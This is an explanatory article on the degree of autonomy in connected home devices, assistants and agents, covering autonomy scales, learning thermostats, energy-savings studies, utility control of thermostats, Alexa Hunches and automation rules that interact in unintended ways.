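# How far connected devices and personal digital assistants act on their own

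## What does it mean for a device or assistant to act on its own?

Connected devices are household appliances, such as thermostats, lamps, locks and robot vacuums, that exchange data and commands over a network. Personal digital assistants are programs, such as Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini, that take requests in ordinary language and answer them or carry them out. Both do part of their work without a person directing each step. A thermostat turns on the boiler while everyone is asleep. A vacuum finds its own path around the chairs. If someone says "it's too dark in here", an assistant may turn up a lamp the person didn't mention.

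People tend to call all of this autonomy, although the cases have little in common. The thermostat follows a procedure that its manufacturer set. The assistant's response comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and nobody specified in advance how it should handle that particular remark. "Degree of autonomy" can usefully mean how much a system does between one human input and the next, which depends on several factors that vary independently.

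### From the control loop to the agent

The oldest mechanism is the control loop, a cycle in which a device measures something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that reads 18 runs the boiler until the reading reaches 20. In Herrenknecht's *in tech we trust*, a company magazine piece, an engineer describes the same cycle in an electric car heater. A companion turns the dial well up to warm the car faster, but this doesn't work because the heating element is either on or off. Below the target it already runs at full power, so a higher target only makes it stop later.

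An automation, which Amazon calls a routine, is a stored rule of the form "when this happens, and if this holds, do that". Home Assistant is a smart-home platform, software that a household uses to list, control and automate devices of many brands. Its *Understanding automations* gives the example of a rule that turns on the living-room lights when Paulus arrives home, if it is after sunset. His arrival is the trigger, and "after sunset" is the condition. Only the trigger starts the automation, and the platform checks the condition at that moment. If Paulus comes home at four and the sun sets at five, the automation doesn't turn on the lights at either time. An automation can also change a thermostat's setting, which gives a control loop a new target.

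An assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers or acts on them, as when someone asks a kitchen speaker for a ten-minute timer. To do more than talk, an assistant built on a language model needs tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* lists smart-home control among the uses, along with sending emails and creating invoices. Google's *Function calling tutorial* gives the example of an imaginary lighting system with a single lamp, which accepts a brightness from 0 to 100 and a colour temperature of daylight, cool or warm. Someone describes the light they want in their own words, and the model converts the description into settings such as brightness 50 and daylight.

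The application around the model, not the model itself, operates the lamp. *Gemini API を使用した関数呼び出し*, the Japanese edition of Google's developer guide, describes the sequence. The developer declares which functions exist. The model receives the user's words and those declarations, and returns either plain text or a function call with its arguments filled in. The application runs the call and passes the result back, after which the model can make another. This division matters for safety because the application can block a call, or hold it until a person agrees, whatever the model produced.

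When the cycle repeats in pursuit of a goal, the assistant has become an agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next step, acts through tools, reads the result and continues. An agent asked why the hallway is always cold might, without having been given those steps, read the hallway sensor, check the radiator valve, find it open, and then check the front-door sensor and find that the door had been ajar for an hour. Many authors use the word more loosely. The textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang discuss in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That includes a thermostat, so the narrower sense is more useful for telling household products apart.

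Each tool needs a connection to the model, and developers who write every connection separately end up with a great many. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application find and use the tools and data of another system. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes servers, which expose data or tools, and clients, the AI applications that connect to them. Its maintainers compare the protocol to a USB-C port. A smart-home platform could run an MCP server that offers "read the bedroom temperature" and "set the bedroom thermostat", and any AI application that supports the standard could then use both. The application's builders and the household, rather than the protocol, decide how much it may do without asking.

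### Five questions to ask of any product

To judge how far a product acts alone, a buyer needs to know more than which of these parts it contains. Five questions cover most of the rest.

1. Who starts the action? A person can speak or press a button, a clock or sensor can set things off, or the software can begin on the strength of its own reading of the situation. Automations are a mixed case: an event starts the rule tonight, but a resident decided months ago that it would.
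2. Who chooses the steps? It may be the resident who wrote the rule, the manufacturer who fixed the procedure, or a model working the steps out on the spot. With a robot vacuum the owner often picks the room and the software picks the route.
3. Who approves? An approval step is a point at which the system must stop until a person agrees, for example before paying. Its worth depends on the person paying attention. Feng and colleagues observe that if a simple approval is all an agent needs to produce a risky result, its risk is similar to that of an agent that never asks.
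4. How wide is the range of actions? It can be one valve, a whole house, or a house plus an email account and a bank card. Width is partly a matter of what anyone can undo afterwards. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated settings, reversibility belongs to the action itself and has nothing to do with who authorised it. A resident's consent does not make a sent email retrievable.
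5. How long does the system run unattended? A spoken command takes seconds, a vacuum's round perhaps an hour, and a thermostat can go for years.

The answers can change even when the assistant's software stays the same. If a household buys a smart lock and links it to its existing assistant, the assistant can take actions it couldn't take before. The same problem affects the certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment can invalidate such a certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

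### Why autonomy differs from capability

Autonomy is different from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A thermostat can work all winter without instructions, even though all it can do is switch the heating. A chatbot without tools can discuss subjects from boiler repair to tenancy law, but it stops when its user stops typing, and it cannot heat a room.

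Feng and colleagues, from whom the survey takes the distinction, treat autonomy as something developers choose. With the same model and tools, developers can make an agent consult the user before each action or let it act without asking. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the tools available. They give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but works through calculations in the background all day without supervision. It has little agency and a lot of autonomy, roughly like the thermostat. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

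Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. In the "Levels of AGI" scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* also covers, higher levels of autonomy become available as systems grow more capable. Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy also depends partly on capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a standby user helps a little more in each round, and the amount of help at which it passes indicates its autonomy level. But an agent can fail the solo round because it is not capable enough or because its makers built it to stop and ask, and the level alone does not show which. For household products, it seems safest to assume that capability limits how much a manufacturer can sensibly leave to the product, and that the manufacturer then decides how much of that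 to allow.

### Two published scales

Ranked levels of automation go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the levels of driving automation back to this scale. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person agrees. Further up, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it ignores the person altogether.

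In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied such a range, from fully manual to fully automatic, separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. They use "automation" to mean a machine taking over any of these functions, which is broader than following a stored rule. A system can be highly automated in some functions and largely manual in others. A leak sensor that sends an alert to a phone gathers and interprets information automatically, but the resident must decide what to do and close the stopcock. With a remote-controlled motorised blind, the resident looks at the sun and decides whether to adjust the blind, and the motor moves it.

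They wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They proposed judging automation first by its effect on the people involved, then by criteria such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They argued that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it. With an automatic thermostat, for example, people no longer have to turn the dial, but when the house is cold at six in the morning, they have to find out why.

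The model fits a home badly in a few respects. A plain thermostat rates as nearly fully automatic on all four functions, and so would an agent running the entire house, because the model does not measure how wide a range of things a system can do or how long it keeps going. The model is also built around a human operator whose job is to work with the system. A home has several residents, and the person who wrote a heating rule may not be the one whose bedroom is cold because of it.

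Feng and colleagues' scale instead measures what the user still has to do, and its five levels are named after the user's roles. Grocery shopping shows the differences.

- Operator (level 1): the user plans the week's meals and asks the agent to look up a price or find a product.
- Collaborator (level 2): the two fill the basket together, and the user can change anything or take over at any moment.
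- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and fills the basket and asks about tastes and budget along the way. The user requests changes but may have no direct means of taking over.
- Approver (level 4): the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step such as payment.
- Observer (level 5): the agent orders and pays. The user can read a log and has an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

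The role names are easy to misread because Morris and colleagues use some of the same words for the machine that Feng and colleagues use for the person. Morris's "consultant" is an AI system that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng's is a person whom a fairly independent agent asks for advice. Authors also disagree about whether the top level exists yet. According to *Defining AI Agents*, fully autonomous agents are not in operation. Feng and colleagues list two examples, Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Both are research systems, so the disagreement may be about what counts as being in operation.

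Feng and colleagues' examples are all software agents of this general sort, and a household device can fit two levels at once. The thermostat runs for months with no user involvement, which suggests the user is an observer, yet anyone passing can turn the dial and take control, as a collaborator can. The scale also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, but a hallway light on a motion sensor receives no request. Assistants raise another problem, since a single product may switch off a lamp without asking but stop for approval before it buys anything. A level therefore describes how a product handles one kind of task, and its level may differ for other tasks.

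### One job done five ways

Lowering the heating at night is a small job that a household can hand over to very different degrees. The versions below are generic, and real products vary in the details.

| Method | Who starts it | Who chooses the steps | Who approves | Range of actions | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command, "heating down to 17" | Resident | Resident | Resident, by giving the command | One setting | Seconds |
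| Fixed schedule | Clock | Resident, in advance | Resident, once, when setting it up | One setting | Until someone changes it |
| Learned schedule | Clock, at a time the software worked out | Software, from past behaviour | Resident, by switching the feature on | One setting | Months, with corrections at the dial |
| Inference from "I'm off to bed" | Resident, without asking for anything | Language model | Nobody, unless the assistant asks | Whatever the assistant can control | Seconds |
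| Agent told to cut the energy bill | Resident once, then the agent | Language model, repeatedly | Depends on the approval steps in its design | Heating, appliances, perhaps the supplier account | Weeks or months |

With the spoken command, the assistant finishes after one tool call. The thermostat's control loop then runs unattended for eight hours, holding 17 degrees until morning, but it determines only when to fire the boiler.

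With a fixed schedule, the resident decides in advance. Someone once chose 17 degrees at half past ten, and the thermostat has applied that setting every night since, even when guests stayed late. A learning thermostat's schedule looks the same to the resident, but software derived the time and temperature from earlier use of the dial, and nobody ever stated the rule. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions distinguish the two schedules. The fixed one automates little beyond watching the clock and carrying out the change, while the learned one also automates the analysis and the decision. Feng and colleagues' levels do not distinguish them, because on an ordinary evening the resident does nothing in either case.

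An assistant that lowers the heating when someone says "I'm off to bed" is acting on an inferred wish, not an order. It may also infer that it should turn off the lamps and lock the front door. These inferences may be wrong if the speaker's partner is still reading downstairs. Asking "shall I turn the heating down as well?" would catch that mistake, but asking every night teaches people to say yes without listening. Feng and colleagues count this rubber-stamping among the open problems of approval, along with getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential. Lowering the heating by three degrees, for example, is trivial in most houses but may not be in one with a newborn.

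An agent told to cut the energy bill has a goal that does not mention heating. It might read the meter data, lower the night temperature by a degree, check the next day's consumption, try another degree, and move the dishwasher to cheaper hours. Lowering the night heating is one of many steps it can take or drop. If the agent can control only the thermostat, the likely worst case is a cold house, and a resident can turn the heat back up. With access to the supplier account, it could sign a two-year contract. Whoever sets the agent up can make it ask before every change, only before signing a contract, or never. The model's skill at comparing tariffs does not determine which of these settings is right.

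## What do connected devices decide without a command?

Some household devices act without a command, even with no assistant or agent directing them. A learning thermostat sets its own heating schedule, and a robot vacuum plans its own route. In some homes, the electricity company adjusts the thermostat with the residents' agreement. Among these devices, the best evidence on how people respond when a machine chooses for them comes from thermostats.

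### How a thermostat works out a schedule

According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, the older Nest Learning Thermostats, up to the third generation, start on the first day. If someone selects 21 degrees, the thermostat holds 21 until someone changes it, and adds that choice to the schedule. On the second day it also begins to estimate when people are at home, from how often they adjust the temperature or walk past. After about a week it becomes less sensitive and responds only to a pattern of at least two similar changes. The days on which those changes fall determine how far the pattern spreads:

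- Two weekdays in a row change every weekday.
- The same day in two successive weeks changes that day of the week.
- A Saturday and the following Sunday change both weekend days.
- A weekday and a weekend day in a row, such as Friday and Saturday, change all seven days.

The last rule can easily go wrong. Suppose a household turns the heating up at ten in the evening on Friday and Saturday because friends are visiting. The thermostat may then heat the house at ten every evening, because it recorded the two changes but not the reason for them. Someone then has to turn the dial back on a couple of evenings or edit the schedule.

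According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the feature that updates the schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, and it does not change entries that people make in the schedule themselves.

The thermostat can also override its schedule and switch to an energy-saving temperature when it detects nobody at home. It can start heating early, too. To reach 21 degrees by seven in the morning, it might turn on the boiler at six, depending on the weather and how quickly the house has warmed up before. An owner who wants an ordinary programmable thermostat has to turn off the learning, the switching between home and away, and the early start. The learning is on by default, so some owners will never have decided whether to use it.

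Owners of the fourth-generation Nest thermostat can choose whether it needs their approval to change its schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three options. In Automatic mode, the thermostat changes the schedule and then notifies the owner. In Suggestions mode, it sends the proposed change to the owner's phone and waits for an answer. The third option is Off, and the owner can switch modes in the Google Home app.

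### Does the automation save energy?

How much a smart thermostat saves depends partly on how the household managed its heating and cooling before. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim on the website of Ecobee, a thermostat manufacturer, that savings on heating and cooling can reach 23%. That figure is relative to a home kept at one temperature all the time, but many people already turn the heating down at night. Google Nest (2024) reports in a white paper on its thermostats that a comparison with a constant 72°F (22°C) gives savings about twice as large as those in field studies.

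Google Nest estimates that its thermostats save 12% of heating energy and 15% of cooling energy. It bases most of this estimate on eight American studies that other organisations funded and ran between 2014 and 2016. Average savings in these studies were 10% for heating and 13% for cooling, with heating savings ranging from 5% in mild Southern California to 13% in Indiana. Each study covered between 25 and 505 homes. Google chose which studies to include, though it published its criteria and acknowledges that none was perfect.

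The remainder comes from Seasonal Savings, an optional feature that gradually moves a household's schedule towards temperatures that cost less to maintain, in very small steps over a few weeks. It can stop or reverse the changes if people keep turning the dial. Google tested it in large trials that offered it to thermostats chosen at random, and the average saving was 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling. This is good evidence that changes chosen by software can save energy, although the trials measured how long the heating and cooling ran, not metered energy use.

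Independent researchers who looked at utility bills found smaller savings. *Northwest Smart Thermostat Research Study* (Gage, Koliner and Shaban, 2021) compared homes with smart thermostats in the north-western United States with similar homes that installed one later. Homes with gas furnaces used 5% less gas but 2.4% more electricity, perhaps because the furnace fan or the air conditioning ran more. Homes with heat pumps used 4.5% less electricity, but there were only 73 of them and the estimate is imprecise. These percentages are of the home's total gas or electricity use, so a 5% cut in gas means a somewhat larger cut in gas for heating. The researchers warn that their sample is probably not representative of the region.

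People often buy a thermostat around the time they renovate or acquire an electric car, which complicates most such comparisons. In the sample Gage and colleagues studied, either change added 700 to 1,100 kilowatt-hours to the home's electricity use, more than the thermostat saved, so they left out households that reported such changes during or after the installation. Google Nest raises the same objection to evaluations of utility rebate schemes, where these changes can make a thermostat appear to save nothing.

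Another finding by Gage and colleagues weakens part of Google's case. Google Nest argues that savings have probably not faded since 2016, partly because its thermostats' scores under Energy Star, the US government's efficiency label, have stayed steady. Those scores are based on data the thermostats collect, such as running times. Gage and colleagues tried to predict the savings on people's bills from this kind of data and found a very weak correlation or none. The scores may still track average savings, since ordinary changes in a household could hide a real link in individual homes, but they are indirect evidence.

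Brandon and colleagues ran the most direct test and found the least favourable results. They recruited 1,385 Californian households in 2012 and 2013 and randomly offered about half of them free installation of a Honeywell smart thermostat. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted that these homes would save 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas.

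Residents' overrides may explain the missing savings. The thermostat's records show that scheduled temperatures matched official efficiency advice on average, but residents overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually in the direction that used more energy. When the researchers compared only the households with efficient settings against the control group, they found the predicted savings. They caution that this isn't proof, since those households may have differed in other ways. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Residents also programmed this early thermostat's schedule themselves, so the trial is better evidence about how people override a schedule than about schedules that software infers.

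Residents behaved differently in a later, peer-reviewed experiment in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied a feature that Ecobee added to thermostats people already owned. The feature cools the house before the expensive hours and then lets the house warm up. If a household has asked for 72°F from eleven to five, the feature may raise the target by one to four degrees. Owners set the feature's strength from 1 to 5, and 1 in effect turns it off.

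In August 2019 Ecobee encouraged a randomly chosen group of thermostat owners to enrol in a feature that reduces air conditioning when electricity is expensive. The analysis covers 1,319 thermostats from that group and 814 whose owners received no encouragement. The feature cut the air conditioning's running time in the expensive hours by about 44 minutes a day, or 88%. Homes were on average 0.20 to 0.25 degrees further from the temperature their residents preferred, and about two-thirds of households saved energy with no loss of comfort. Residents rarely overrode the feature, and few turned it off.

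Blonz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Californian trial to the time-varying prices and the newer technology. The small change in temperature may matter just as much, because people have little reason to override something they barely notice. The Ontario owners had also volunteered to share their data with researchers, so they may be more tolerant of automatic adjustments than most people. Each household gained a modest 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. The electricity system benefits more. The researchers estimate that 100,000 such thermostats would lower Ontario's demand by 8 to 11 megawatts on an average summer afternoon, about a quarter of the output of a small power station that runs only at peak times.

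### Robots that choose a route

A robot vacuum makes many more choices than a thermostat. In a typical model, a camera or a lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser light, scans the rooms during the first run. The software builds a floor plan from the measurements while estimating the robot's position on it. It then divides the plan into areas and covers each one, usually along the walls first and then in parallel strips. If a chair is in the way, the robot drives round it and returns to the strip. When the battery runs low, the robot goes back to its dock, and many models later resume where they stopped. The owner may only set a weekly schedule and mark a few no-go zones on the map.

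Detecting an obstacle is easier than deciding what to do about it. A vacuum can safely bump a table leg, but a charging cable may get tangled in its brush. Home & Decor's *Roborock Unveils the World’s First ‘Stair-Climbing’ Vacuum at CES 2026* relays a claim by Roborock, a Chinese manufacturer, that the vision system in its new vacuums recognises more than 200 objects. That figure doesn't show how often the robot mistakes a cable for a shadow, which matters more to the owner.

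Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with a mechanical arm, went on sale soon after CES in January 2025, according to BGR's *Roborock's Latest Robot Vacuums Do More Than Climb Stairs* (2026). The arm in principle lets the vacuum move objects instead of avoiding them. The robot then has to decide what it may pick up and where to put it down, and a resident may come home to find something has been moved.

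At the same show a year later, Roborock presented the Saros Rover, a vacuum on two wheeled legs. Roborock says the legs rise and lower independently, which keeps the body level on uneven ground and lets the robot make small jumps. According to HotHardware's *Roborock Saros Rover Robot Vacuum With AI-Powered Legs Can Jump*, it can get over obstacles up to 10 centimetres high and cleans stairs as it climbs them. Stairs have confined robot vacuums to the floor where their owners put them down. A robot that climbs stairs can cover the whole house in one run, but it can also fall down them. The Rover climbed stairs in a demonstration, but BGR reported in January 2026 that Roborock was still developing it and had announced neither a release date nor a final list of features.

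Robot mowers do much the same job outdoors as robot vacuums do indoors. At the 2026 show, Roborock announced that it was entering the American mower market with a model that uses lidar. A mower needs more reliable navigation than a vacuum, even if the software is similar, because a mowed flower bed is harder to fix than a missed patch of floor.

### When the power company adjusts the thermostat

A thermostat heats or cools towards its target temperature, regardless of who set it. Gage and colleagues describe manufacturers and other companies that connect to thermostats remotely, "usually with user consent", and nudge them towards a more efficient schedule. When demand approaches the limit of supply, electricity companies use the same access to raise the target temperature in thousands of air-conditioned homes for a few hours. They pay the households for taking part.

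Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, runs a programme that lets it adjust members' thermostats. CPR News (2022) reported that members received a $100 credit for joining and $25 for each year they stayed. The company had adjusted their thermostats 35 times in six years, and had let members override the change each time.

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), 22,000 Xcel customers lost control of their thermostats for hours, the company confirmed. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes a resident of Arvada who tried to turn up the air conditioning and read on the thermostat that an energy emergency had locked the temperature, which stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some people reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

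The hot weather was partly to blame, but a 750-megawatt coal unit, Comanche 3, had also failed unexpectedly that day. An Xcel vice-president told CPR News that the company had no time to give notice. Another Xcel executive told Denver7 that the programme was voluntary and members had agreed to give up some control. The Arvada resident said he had no idea the company could lock him out. Both accounts may be accurate. The programme's website presented it as a way to help on the hottest summer days, according to CPR News, and did not mention equipment failures.

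The members had agreed once, when they joined, and in practice they also had a say in each change because they could override it. They had used the override for six years and could reasonably have assumed it was permanent, but it was a setting that the utility could change. The Ontario feature also made homes warmer at busy times, but residents there could always turn the temperature back down.

Programmes of this sort, which the industry calls virtual power plants, are growing. A company coordinates many small devices so that together they relieve the grid as a power station would. A car charger can pause, for example, and a home battery can supply the house or the grid. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated North American capacity at 37.5 gigawatts in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024*. The firm's 2026 figure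 is just over 47 gigawatts, according to T&D World's *New Jersey Joins Growing VPP Movement in PJM Region*.

Homes account for a minority of this capacity, though the share depends on the measure. Ohm Analytics, another research firm, counted more than 38 gigawatts enrolled in the United States at the end of 2025, about a third of it residential, according to pv magazine USA's *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity* (2026). The residential part would be nearly 13 gigawatts, about 17 times the capacity of Comanche 3. Energy-Storage.news gives a residential share of 10.2% for the narrower category of capacity that takes part in wholesale electricity markets. Enrolled capacity overstates what a utility can rely on wherever residents can override.

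Programmes differ in how they obtain consent. New Jersey's will be opt-in and cover thermostats, batteries, car chargers and water heaters. It is due to start with four utilities in October 2027. Puerto Rico's energy regulator approved automatic enrolment for home batteries, and the programme there grew by 460 megawatts in 2025. Automatic enrolment removes the decision to join, the one decision every member in Colorado had made. This matters especially for batteries, because energy sent to the grid is no longer available if the house loses power.

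These programmes also reach more of the home than they used to. pv magazine USA's *States and utilities took 106 actions to advance VPPs in 2025* (2026) describes a shift from single technologies to combinations of them, and reports that 35 states and the District of Columbia took some action in 2025. One project is a new 125-megawatt Xcel programme in Colorado. *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Renew Home, a company that coordinates smart thermostats, renamed itself Everyday Electric in October 2026 and launched what it calls a whole-home virtual power plant.

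### Are the most independent devices the narrowest?

The five questions from the previous section give these answers for the devices above. The vacuum and mower entries describe typical models.

| Device | Who starts it | Who chooses the steps | Who approves | Range of actions | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest thermostat, Automatic mode | Clock or sensors | Software, from past changes | Nobody for each change; the owner gets a notice | Heating and cooling | Months |
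| Nest thermostat, Suggestions mode | Software proposes a change | Software | Owner, for each change to the schedule | Heating and cooling | Until the next suggestion |
| Ecobee price feature | Clock and electricity price | Software, within limits the owner sets | Owner, on enrolling | Cooling, by a few degrees | A summer or longer |
| Robot vacuum or mower | Owner or a schedule | Software, on its own map | Owner, by starting it or setting the schedule | Floors or lawn; with an arm, loose objects too | One run, or weeks on a schedule |
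| Thermostat in Xcel's programme | Utility | Utility | Member, on joining; normally also by not overriding | One setting, in thousands of homes at once | Hours |

The consumer devices that act most independently are plausibly those that can do the least. The thermostat fits this pattern, since owners leave it alone for months and a mistake usually means no more than a chilly evening. A robot vacuum can go wrong in more ways, and owners tend to deal with it more often, if only to empty it or free it when it gets stuck.

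The Nest thermostat can do the same things in both modes, but in one it waits for permission to change the schedule, so a narrow range of actions does not by itself make a device independent. A narrow range makes it reasonable to skip the approval step, but the manufacturer and the owner still have to decide to skip it.

Robot vacuums are a more serious counterexample to the claim that devices with a narrower range of actions are more independent. A thermostat runs longer without attention, but a vacuum has a wider range and chooses far more of its own steps, in rooms that change from day to day. A vacuum that climbs stairs or moves objects would decide even more for itself, provided its maker lets it do so without asking. The claim therefore holds better for how long a device runs than for how much it decides.

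The Colorado case also shows that the range of a device's actions is hard to measure. Xcel changed only one number on a thermostat in an Arvada home, but it was changing the temperature in thousands of homes to make up for a failed power station. Even within one home, that number can matter a great deal if it is 88°F and someone there copes badly with heat. A short list of possible actions is therefore a weak reason to leave a device alone. Residents could tolerate a wrong prediction by their thermostat mainly because they noticed it within minutes and could turn the dial, but the dial did not work that afternoon.

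## How do home automations start and run by themselves?

Automations can do more than a learned heating schedule because they can link any devices on the same smart-home platform. For example, a valve can close when a sensor detects a leak, and the front door can lock when the last person leaves. Residents used to write all these rules themselves, and many still do, but software now drafts the rules in some products and decides when to act in others.

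### How a platform runs a stored rule

The platform records each device's current state: the hall lamp is off, the back door is shut, the bedroom is at 19 degrees. When a device reports a change that matches a rule's trigger, the platform checks the rule's conditions against this record and sends the commands if the conditions are met. Each device that receives a command then reports its new state, which can trigger another rule, even if nobody intended the two rules to be linked.

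Google calls the trigger a starter. According to Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions*, a rule can have several starters, and any one of them can set it off. The owner chooses whether all of the rule's conditions must be met or just one. Actions can run together or in sequence, for example the kitchen lights at eight o'clock and the living-room lights twenty seconds later. A rule can also run only once. If someone asks for the lights to come on "next time I get home", Google Home deletes the rule once it starts.

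The rules can run on a hub in the house or on the platform's servers. Home Assistant usually runs on a small computer at home, so a rule that links a local sensor to a local lamp keeps working when the internet connection fails. In a cloud-based system, a motion sensor's report may go to the sensor manufacturer's server, then to the platform's, then to the lamp manufacturer's, before a lamp in the same room comes on. Google warns that its automations can depend on the internet, the home Wi-Fi and the services of both Google and the device makers. It describes them as a convenience and tells people not to create any that could cause harm by failing to start or stop. Switching off a heater in a child's bedroom would be a bad use of an automation, because the heater could stay on if the automation failed.

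Local control removes some of these links. In mid-2026 Google was previewing it for Android users with a suitable hub and devices that support Matter, an industry standard for controlling devices of different brands. But a hub can't locally control a device that takes commands only from its maker's server.

### Time, sensors and presence

A clock is the simplest trigger and the least likely to be wrong. Google Home accepts a fixed time, a date, or an offset such as ten minutes after sunset. Its sensor triggers include humidity, water leaks, low batteries, a washing machine that has stopped, and a chicken-coop gate that is less than 90% open. Some readings can start a rule but can't serve as a condition. Google lists temperature sensors among these, so a rule can start when the room passes 26 degrees, but it may not be able to start at six o'clock only if the room is above 26 degrees.

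Detecting whether anyone is home is harder, because no single sensor can do it. Platforms estimate presence from evidence such as motion, activity on household devices and the location of people's phones. Many systems use a geofence, a virtual boundary around the house, and treat a phone that crosses it as a person leaving or arriving. They therefore count someone who goes out without their phone as still at home, and may not count a visitor.

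Automations can also affect the estimate of whether anyone is home. Google lists as a known issue that a rule that plays or pauses media may switch the home between Home and Away when media players contribute to presence sensing. For example, if a rule plays the radio to deter burglars while a household is on holiday, the platform might switch to Home and turn up the heating.

People sometimes want a reminder at a moment that their home can't detect. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, the title of a 2026 paper, is an example. A door sensor can detect the front door opening, but by then the resident is on the way out. The paper describes a chatbot that turns such requests, written in everyday language, into executable reminders, taking into account which sensors the home has and whether the request is feasible.

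### Hunches: acting on an inferred habit

Amazon introduced Hunches in 2018 as reminders for when someone seemed to have forgotten to turn off a light or lock a door. From December 2020, customers could let Alexa act on a hunch without asking first (Grossman, 2020, *Now Available*). If Alexa estimates that everyone is out or asleep, it can turn off the lights or set the thermostat to the temperature the household prefers at such times. The customer has to turn this on, and Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* describes separate settings for lights, for plugs and switches, and for groups of devices.

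Amazon Science's *The science behind Hunches* explains how the system infers a habit. Several models contribute to each decision by estimating how light it is, whether people have left or gone to sleep, and which devices to control. Picking the device is difficult because its name may not indicate where it is or what it powers. A "bedroom light" can be in a closet, and "Plug 1" can power a Christmas tree.

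A neural network converts each device's name, groupings and past use into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network uses the embedding to predict whether the device will be on at a given time. Devices that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. For example, a light named "First Light" got numbers close to those of devices called "porch" and "outside", which people tend to leave on for hours. Another model predicts whether the customer would accept a particular hunch.

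The networks learn from many customers' homes, so they can make predictions even for someone who owns one speaker and one bulb. They are less well suited to unusual households, such as that of a night-shift worker who uses the kitchen light at different times from most people. Amazon Science says it would like to offer more personalised services than patterns common to many homes allow.

A thermostat's own schedule could conflict with Hunches, so Amazon lets only one of them control the thermostat. Grossman gives the example of Resideo's Honeywell Home thermostats, where turning on Hunches turns off the thermostat's schedule and geofence, and turning the schedule back on turns off Hunches. This prevents a conflict over one device, but a hunch about the lights could still set off some other rule.

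### Rules from a sentence and triggers from a camera

Google's Help me create uses a language model to turn a user's explicit request into an automation. It was available only in a public preview when 9to5Google (2024) described it in December. According to Google, it now requires a paid Google Home Premium subscription, and only adult administrators of the home can use it. One of Google's examples is a request to turn off the lights and TV, set the temperature to 68°F (20°C) and announce bedtime on the speakers "at 11 pm when someone is home". The model turns 11 pm into the starter, someone's presence into the condition and the rest into actions.

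The user then reviews the draft, can change any part of it, and has to save it before it takes effect. Once saved, it runs like a rule entered by hand. If the draft depends on a device the home lacks, the app can save it only as an inactive rule until someone corrects it. Google also suggests vaguer requests, such as "Help me sleep better", which leave the model to choose the actions as well. Amazon says Alexa+, its newer assistant, similarly lets people create routines entirely by voice.

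In May 2026 Google added camera triggers that users describe in their own words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Car door left open". Earlier camera rules could respond only to set categories, such as people, packages, animals and vehicles. According to the changelog reproduced by Droid Life, users should describe only what the camera can clearly see, and should write "person" or "someone" instead of a name unless they have turned on face recognition. The user still chooses the action in advance, but Google's Gemini model determines whether each new scene matches the description.

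As of July 2026, the feature required the more expensive Advanced plan and worked only in US English. Google warns that a camera event may take "a minute or so" to start the rule, and that people should not rely on it for anything urgent or for safety and security. That delay hardly matters for a message that a parcel has arrived, but a rule meant to light the path for children walking to the door may run after they are inside. Google also cautions that lighting, weather and the camera's position affect what its cameras detect, so some events may not start the rule.

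### Two sensible rules and an empty house

Suppose a household has a motorised living-room window and an alarm. One resident writes a cooling rule: when the living room passes 26 degrees, open the window. Another is tired of setting off the siren by airing the bedroom, and writes an airing rule: when a window opens, disarm the alarm. A third rule arms the alarm when everyone has left. On a hot day the states might change like this:

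| Time | What happens | Window | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The last resident leaves and the arming rule runs | Closed | Armed |
| 15:10 | The room passes 26 degrees and the cooling rule runs | Opens | Armed |
| 15:11 | The sensor reports an open window and the airing rule runs | Open | Disarmed |
| 18:00 | The first resident comes home | Open | Disarmed |

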